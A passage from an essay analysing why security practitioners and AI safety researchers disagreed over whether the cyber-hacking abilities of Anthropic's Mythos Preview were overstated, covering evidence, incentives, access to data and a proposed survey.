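The organization 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and makes podcasts and videos about AI risk, published a video about Mythos Preview a few days after the model launched. Some people thought the video was alarmist. One critic, whom Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours calls Matthew, pointed out that no visible disaster had followed. Wiblin answered in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question in his title, but that the lack of disasters wasn't strong evidence either way. The safeguards might be working, most break-ins might be going unnoticed, criminals might be slow to change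 their methods, or attackers might not yet have anything close to Mythos Preview.

An example with made-up numbers shows when Wiblin is right. Suppose someone is 50% confident that Anthropic's claims are accurate, and then two months pass without a visible disaster.

| Who can use the model | Chance of a visible disaster if the claims are accurate | Chance if they are exaggerated | Confidence after two quiet months |
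|---|---|---|---|
| Selected partners only | 5% | 1% | 49% |
| Anyone, without safeguards | 60% | 5% | 30% |

If attackers can't use a model, a period without reported harm is almost no evidence of what the model can do. Practitioners are right to want evidence of harm once a model is widely available, because the absence of harm is then much more informative. Matthew's argument was weak in the spring of 2026 mainly because Anthropic was restricting access.

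Wiblin's answer also has a weakness, because someone with four explanations for an absence of harm may never have to change their mind. He partly dealt with this by pointing to the hashes Anthropic published, which committed it to particular files before anyone could see them. He wrote that Anthropic's credibility would suffer if the files turned out to be worthless.

He also thought Matthew was asking about the wrong thing. Even if benchmarks show ability rising steadily, that rise can cause a sudden change in what attackers accomplish, because a model that completes only 95% of an attack steals nothing and a small improvement may let it steal everything.

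### Bug reports and benchmark scores

Stenberg and Epoch AI judged the same model using different evidence. Stenberg's team read reports about their own code, while Epoch AI combined benchmark scores into an index.

Stenberg's evidence comes from a single program, but it is easier to check because anyone who knows the code can examine a bug. Epoch AI's index covers far more, but readers have to trust the benchmarks and the method of combining them. Neither result refutes the other, because the scan tested the ability to find flaws, while the index mostly tested the ability to exploit them.

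### The worst case and the typical company

In the video, Wiblin called Mythos Preview "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the line and explained his reasoning. The model could apparently find serious zero-days in all the main browsers and operating systems, which put it roughly level with the best state hackers. Those hackers can break into nearly any ordinary person's or company's devices if they try hard enough, so he reasoned that the model probably could too, with enough time and some help from Anthropic.

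Each step sounds reasonable, but if each of three steps is 80% likely given the one before, the conclusion is only about 51% likely. Wiblin identified the weak points himself: only the best state-level attackers have shown they can break into iPhones remotely, Anthropic hadn't published enough to show that the model could break into fully updated Windows, Mac and Linux machines, and a model that finds serious flaws may still be unable to combine them into a complete attack. Guerrero-Saade had much the same complaint about arguments for an AI takeover.

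A reader who works in detection and response replied under Wiblin's post that people outside security hear models will soon be able to exploit any system in the world, but that a model doesn't have to do that to cause serious trouble. The reader was worried about ordinary companies. If attackers automate parts of their work, defenders have less time to react, and many security teams already have too few people and too many alerts.

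Security people do think about worst cases. Herley quotes a popular security textbook that tells designers to assume that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can", and objects that many things that can happen never do. People who design secure systems are trained to think about what an attacker could do, but a security team with three staff and 200 alerts has to focus on the attacks that are likely that day.

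### False alarms and late warnings

Isaac Evans of Semgrep complained in May 2026 of "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". By then, officials in several countries had met with banks to discuss Mythos Preview, and the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models. Evans called the model "a real technical advance", according to Insurance Journal, but he thought the response went beyond the evidence.

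Fox, who was not replying to Evans, explained why a government might act anyway. For years, he wrote, people had dismissed the danger of AI hacking as "just benchmarks" or pointed out that it had done no visible harm. He argued that this position seems reasonable until it turns out to be wrong. His argument has an obvious gap, because it would apply equally well to any danger that hasn't happened yet and includes no standard for how much evidence is enough.

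A simple rule helps to fill the gap. Suppose a precaution costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of *L* if it is. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of the danger is greater than *C* / *L*. The figures here are invented:

| | Cost of acting | Loss prevented if the danger is real | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small company's security team | $50,000 | $200,000 | 25% |
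| A finance ministry | $1 million | $1 billion | 0.1% |

Suppose a government ministry and a company's security team both think there's a 5% chance that the danger AI developers describe is real. The ministry should act on that chance, but the company shouldn't, and its security team would be right to spend its money on installing known fixes. The two would seem to disagree about the evidence even though they agree about it.

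The rule leaves out some drawbacks. A false alarm makes people less likely to listen to the next one. Precautions may also last longer than anyone intended, if Herley is right that no evidence can show a precaution is unnecessary. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may leave them stuck with measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

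Different stakes could explain much of Evans's disagreement with policymakers, but not all of it, because he also objected to the evidence itself.

### Is it just about money?

Many people in these disputes had something to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models, and security companies sell protection against attackers who use them. In 2011, Brito and Watkins worried about a "cyber-industrial complex" that would help create demand for its own products. Illumio's paid article about Mythos is a good example of this.

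Commercial interest helps explain the tone of many announcements, but it is a poor predictor of which side someone will take. A security company can promote its product by saying either that AI attackers are dangerous or that AI models are overrated. Illumio made the first argument, and AISLE's test with small models suited the second. Stenberg called the Mythos launch marketing even though he had no rival product to sell.

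Fox used commercial interest to defend Anthropic. He argued that a company that had spent more than $1 billion on a model would hardly withhold it just for publicity, because it couldn't earn the money back without releasing it. This is a fair point, but Anthropic wasn't giving up all of its income from the model. Its partners were due to pay for it once their free credits ran out. Fox's $1 billion was also hypothetical, not a figure Anthropic had published.

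### Access to the evidence

Unequal access to evidence explains more of the disagreement than differences in how the two communities judge it. Anthropic could read GTG-1002's prompts and the company's critics couldn't, so they would have disagreed about the report even if they had judged evidence the same way. After the attack on Hugging Face, the victim, the developer and outside investigators all published what they knew. Some still called the story exaggeration or public relations, but people argued much less about whether AI agents had broken in.

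Wiblin noticed that banks, governments and software companies with more information than he had were acting as though Anthropic's claims were true. He couldn't tell whether they had seen good evidence, had signed nondisclosure agreements, or wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Outsiders often have this problem because the best-informed people are usually less free to speak.

Access didn't produce complete agreement, though. People who accepted that Mythos Preview was better still disagreed about how much that mattered. Insurance Journal quoted an experienced vulnerability researcher who had used the model early and still thought finding bugs with AI was old news. The researcher accepted that it found more than its predecessors with a weaker prompt, which makes it easier for less skilled people to use. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street thought the computing and supporting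 software the model needed would keep some people out for a while, but that this barrier would fall "pretty quickly".

### What does "overstated" mean?

Much of this disagreement came from people using the same word for different questions. When someone said that Mythos Preview's abilities had been overstated, they could have meant any of these:

- It wasn't much better than the previous models.
- It couldn't do what Anthropic said it could.
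- It wouldn't change much for most companies.
- Governments didn't need to respond.

The early user's remark that finding bugs with AI was nothing new supports only the first of these. Wiblin took the same kind of fact as bad news, because if older or cheaper models could already do much of this work, attackers could get the ability sooner. He didn't care much how large the jump between models had been, because what society needs to do depends on what the models can do now and how fast they are improving.

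Both reactions make sense. The size of the improvement matters for deciding whether Anthropic deserves credit for a breakthrough, while the absolute level of ability matters for deciding whether to prepare for attacks. Asking people which of the four they meant would have ended some of these arguments without new evidence.

### People who work in both fields

Describing the communities as two cultures can also make them sound more separate than they are. Heelan runs careful experiments on new models, SpecterOps built cyber ranges for AISI, and XBOW's engineers work on connecting language models to hacking tools. Practitioners also disagree with one another, as Ptacek and the sceptics did over Anthropic's announcements.

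Kruse and Silvast offer a better way to think about such people in their discussion of "alignment work", the continuous effort that lets specialists pass knowledge to one another without becoming the same kind of specialist. (The term has nothing to do with aligning AI.) Crime scene technicians and forensic scientists do this with evidence from the same crime. SpecterOps did something similar when it turned its experience of real company networks into a test that AISI could run and score.

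Kruse and Silvast also describe "boundary objects", things that different groups can use together even though they understand them differently. For example, a maintainer treats a CVE as a flaw to fix, while an evaluator may treat it as a data point. Sharing them makes cooperation easier but also hides disagreements. Epoch AI's count of CVEs had this problem because companies group their bugs differently.

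The two communities want some of the same things. The security experts Johnson interviewed in September 2026 argued against predictions of an AI apocalypse, but also complained about the lack of federal oversight and of truly independent review. Fox, who was much more worried about AI, thought people on both sides of the Mythos argument should be able to agree on public oversight.

The two communities' different habits of judging evidence still help explain why djnn first asked for indicators of compromise and why Wiblin used a trend and a probability. Money and access don't explain those choices. But the same person can have both habits.

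### Nobody has surveyed the two groups

Security practitioners and AI safety researchers do not appear to have answered the same questions about AI hacking in any published survey or expert elicitation. The evidence for a divide is mostly quotations, blog posts and public arguments. Journalists chose many of the people quoted and may have looked for people who disagreed. Nobody knows what the average practitioner thinks, or whether the average AI safety researcher would disagree much.

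A useful survey would ask both groups about events with a deadline and a clear outcome. It could ask how likely it is that, by the end of 2027, a national cybersecurity agency will publicly blame AI agents for shutting down a hospital for a week. Both groups would answer, read the same complete logs from a recent attack, and answer again. If their average answers started 40 percentage points apart and ended 5 apart, unequal access to evidence would explain most of the disagreement. If they were still 35 points apart, the researchers would have to look for differences in the groups' reasoning or prior beliefs. A developer would have to let outsiders read the logs, which so far has been the hardest part to arrange.
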